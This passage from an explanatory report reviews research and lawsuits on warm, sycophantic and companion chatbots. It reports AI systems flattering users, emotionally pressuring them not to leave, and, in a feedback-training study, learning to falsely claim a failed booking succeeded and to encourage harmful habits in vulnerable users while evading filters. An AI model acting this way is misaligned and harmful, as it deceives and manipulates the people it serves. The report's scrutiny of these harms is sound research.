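Making the female agent warmer could also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

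*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, compared models trained to be warm with the originals. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise on each of the four sets of plain questions was below 9. In one example, the question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will call this a hoax, but a warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

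Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth is the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

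Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who want to be kind often soften the truth, so models may learn from human writing that warm language goes with agreement. The people who rate replies during training may also reward warmth over correctness.

Instructing models to be warm reduced performance less than training them to be warm, and less consistently, but performance still fell by up to 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs. Brennan and Cheong found no such loss when they gave the same model 17 different characters. Every character correctly answered the questions that had verifiable answers. However, the questions seem to have been easier, and most of the characters were not designed to be warm.

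Weidinger et al. worried about misplaced trust, but Ibrahim et al.'s result points to a danger in the model itself. Someone who trusts a warm chatbot as much as a neutral one will still end up with more false beliefs, because the warm one makes more mistakes. The five models all date from 2024, and companies may have since found ways to train for both warmth and accuracy. But OpenAI reversed a personality update to GPT-4o over sycophancy, so the problem also occurs in commercial products.

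### Can models learn to manipulate?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to deceive and manipulate users if that pleased them, much as the negotiating networks had learned to bluff. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make the replies users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely, and repeated the cycle.

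In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way only the model could see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to make the trip. In another task, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

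Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and tried subtler ways to discourage users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models. This is a serious limitation of testing in general, because a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty will pass most tests that don't include similar users.

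All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not show how many real users do. It is plausible that some do, since Cheng et al.'s participants preferred the chatbot that approved of their behaviour. Williams et al. also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

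Developers remain interested in engagement. *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of choices people make in interactive stories, presents modelling engagement as at least as important as modelling competence, and warns that the same methods could be used to make products addictive. The best current models predict these choices poorly, so tailoring manipulation to real people may be harder than tailoring it to simulated ones.

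### What companion apps say when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Five of the six apps did so at least some of the time.

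| App | How it describes itself | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | "Free, Private, and Unrestricted AI character chats" | 59% |
| Talkie | "Create Your AI-Powered Universe with Talkie" | 57% |
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | 31% |
| Character.ai | "Millions of user-created Characters and voices" | 26.5% |
| Chai | "Social AI platform" | 13.5% |
| Flourish | "24/7 Wellness Buddy" | 0% |

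The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular role-play characters, so some of the more dramatic replies may be what fans of those characters want.

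To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After saying goodbye, those who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.2 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds, which is a large relative increase but only 82 seconds longer. Curiosity kept people reading after this hook, while pushier lines made some angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

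In another experiment, participants who read a clingy or coercive farewell were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one, but those who read the hook were not. A company that tracks cancellations might therefore drop the clingy lines and keep the more effective hook.

De Freitas has since argued that simulated distress exploits people's urge to look after others, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. The experiment offers little support for this, since guilt did not explain why people stayed. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect on users who are already attached. Researchers have not yet tested that prediction.

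The audit also doesn't establish where the tactics come from. A designer may have told the companion to keep users talking. Training on engagement may have produced the behaviour without anyone asking for it, as it did in Williams et al.'s simulations. The model may also be imitating clingy lovers in fiction, or following a description that a user wrote. The differences between apps don't identify the cause. Chai's researchers described training chatbots for engagement in 2023, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid these tactics, but it differs from the others in purpose, legal form and lack of paid extras, any of which might be the reason.

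The companies could find the cause of these replies by sending the same goodbyes to their models with and without the app's instructions, and before and after training on engagement. If removing the instructions stopped the behaviour, whoever wrote them would have caused it, and rewriting them would probably fix it. If the behaviour appeared only after the engagement training, the company would have to change what it rewards. In either case, a company that knows about these replies and keeps them has made a design choice, even if nobody designed them originally.

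## Surveys of companion users, reported incidents and lawsuits

In the trials that lasted several weeks, researchers picked the chatbot that people used. Surveys can reach people who chose their own companion and kept it for years, and court cases describe users who may have come to serious harm. Both are weaker evidence of causation than experiments, but they cover situations that no researcher could ethically set up.

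### A year with Character.ai

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how comfortable they felt telling the chatbots personal things. Six more questions measured well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people.

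People who used the chatbots more intensively in the first survey used them more for companionship a year later and felt more comfortable confiding in them. Comfort with confiding in the first survey did not predict heavier use later, so this comfort may be more a result of heavy use than a cause of it.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that chatbots lower well-being by taking up time that users would have spent with other people. They express the links in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In the follow-up survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact. People with one standard deviation more contact had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying these gives the part of the association that runs through contact:

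−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is very small. Answers to the seven-point life satisfaction question had a standard deviation of 1.76 points, so a difference of this size would be about 0.04 points.

The results from Zhang and colleagues don't really support the abstract's claim that the link between chatbot use and lower well-being is mainly due to reduced in-person contact. After they accounted for contact, more intense use was still associated with well-being 0.06 standard deviations lower, more than twice the part explained by contact. This remaining difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

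The survey also can't show that the chatbots caused any of this. Zhang and colleagues took earlier well-being into account, but they asked about in-person contact only in the follow-up, when they measured well-being again. Some people might have turned to a chatbot because they had lost touch with friends. Chatbot use reported in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

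About 63% of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it cannot remove differences they did not measure.

Kirk et al.'s four-week trial found no discernible effect on psychosocial health, but a real effect this small would have been hard to detect. The average effect can also be small even when a few people are doing much worse.

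### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

Williams et al. had shown that training a model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users could teach it to manipulate them. In April 2025, OpenAI added real users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a "reward signal" based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, several such signals score the model's responses on matters such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

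The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the users' reaction.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a later explanation, OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

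OpenAI's explanation is unusually good evidence about a commercial product because it comes from the people who trained the model. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may not be the main cause. The failed user test is perhaps more worrying, because Cheng et al.'s participants also preferred the chatbot that approved of them. Users are therefore likely to say they like a sycophantic model when a company asks them.

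OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. Some people were now using ChatGPT much like the therapy chatbots that the taxonomy had left out, although it was a general assistant and not designed as a therapist.

### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she alleges that he became addicted to the app and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He arguably took some of the character's replies as encouragement to die.

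Several of her allegations match steps that the taxonomy predicted:

- **Trust.** Garcia alleges that the company promoted characters that insisted they were real people. Others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and claimed expertise in CBT, much like the chatbot therapist that Weidinger et al. had invented in 2021. Goldman thinks that these labels were more like part of a game than advertising for a licensed service.
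- **Disclosure.** She alleges that the company used her son's personal data to hold his attention and so obtain more data. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".
- **Reliance and harm.** Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports her claim that hours of manipulative and obscene replies pushed him into depression and suicide.

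Garcia also alleges that Google employees warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. DeepMind researchers published the taxonomy the same year, so if she is right, people in two parts of the same corporate group had much the same worry.

Character.ai responded that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide a space that was "engaging and safe", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. It asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but the judge largely refused in May 2025. The company later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no court decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

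### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025. According to a summary of their complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents allege that it went on to encourage self-harm and even instruct him in it, and that it presented itself as understanding him better than his family did.

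If the allegations are true, Adam went through all four steps in a few months: he came to trust ChatGPT with schoolwork, told it about his distress, relied on it in a crisis and drew away from people who might have helped. He first used it for help with homework, unlike the user Weidinger et al. imagined, who wanted therapy or a friend. A safeguard that applied only to companion apps would not have covered his use of ChatGPT.

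OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The last point does little to settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous answer. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT.

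Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI later described as more balanced.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others. The lawyers who requested the grouping allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through a memory full of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, and constant availability that could replace human relationships. Apart from sycophancy, these allegations resemble the harms in the taxonomy's fifth area.

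### The suits of October 2026

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that over about three months ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause.

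Unlike the allegations in the Garcia case, this one describes neither a romance nor a false therapist. It is closer to Weidinger et al.'s prediction about manipulation, that whoever steers a conversation decides which themes come up. The full chat records should show whether ChatGPT introduced the subject. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. According to their lawyers, Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information.

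On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing the same information with parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

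The states' main charge is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to build dependency. A state could win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were false, without proving that the company intended to manipulate anyone.

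OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since reported that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

The day before the states sued OpenAI, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company also blamed high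 development costs.

### What these cases can show

A well-documented case can show that a sequence of events is possible and how it unfolds. Chat records are unusually good for this because they preserve each message in order, while a patient and a therapist would have to rely on memory. The records could show whether a user confided before or after the chatbot claimed to care. However, lawyers for each side choose which passages appear in the complaint and the company's reply.

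Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, because lawyers take on the most serious cases and people don't sue over conversations that helped them. A lawsuit also cannot show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The lawyers in the coordinated California cases cite over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which would make 0.15% about a million people.

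These figures do not measure harm from ChatGPT. Any group of 700 million people will include many who are in crisis for other reasons, and some of them may have found the conversation useful. A count of distressed users also has no comparison. OpenAI could learn more by using data it already has to check whether signs of distress became more common among existing users in the few days when the sycophantic GPT-4o was live, and whether they fell again afterwards, though this would cover only short-term effects.

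### Is a chatbot a speaker or a product?

Weidinger and colleagues predicted an accountability shift, in which people blame the chatbot and overlook the company behind it. So far, the courts have not shifted blame in this way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines, for example, argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This argument depends on a manufacturer being responsible for the product.

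In the Garcia case, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.ai as a product where the claims arose from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. She was "not prepared" to hold that Character.ai's output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company defend its users' right to receive that output. Google remained in the case as an alleged component supplier.

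Goldman strongly disagrees with the ruling. He thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it tells people. The second objection is a serious problem for the taxonomy's harms, because a chatbot's warmth and its claims to have feelings are design choices that reach the user as words. A court could put them on either side of Conway's line.

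Goldman also notes that the companies relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words and avoided saying who had produced them. This comes close to an accountability shift because it identifies no one as the author. In other cases, OpenAI's defense has focused on the user. It blamed Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, and in a suit over a mass shooting in Florida it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

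None of these rulings is final. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before a jury could decide whether they were. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI continue in April 2026, but the judge was deciding whether the family could sue in two courts at once. Lawsuits are also poor evidence of what users believe, because people who blame the chatbot rather than the company have little reason to hire a lawyer.

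Even if a court holds the maker responsible, victims may not receive full damages when the company is bankrupt.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, and must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. New York has required similar notices for users of any age since November 2025.

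Disclosure should help people who have a false belief, such as a child talking to a character that insists it is real. But it is unlikely to stop mindless anthropomorphism, which doesn't require a false belief, and Cheng et al.'s results suggest that it would do little against sycophancy either. Character.ai displayed a warning that its characters' replies were made up, but Garcia argues that the warning was ineffective.

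Regularly reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could even increase one of the risks. If people confide in it because a machine cannot judge them, the reminders may encourage them to reveal more.

The break reminders and the procedure for suicidal users look more promising, because they can work whatever the user believes about the chatbot. But a reminder to take a break will do less if the companion answers the user's goodbye with a plea to stay. Researchers could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of an app's adult users and comparing how long the two groups stay and how much they disclose.
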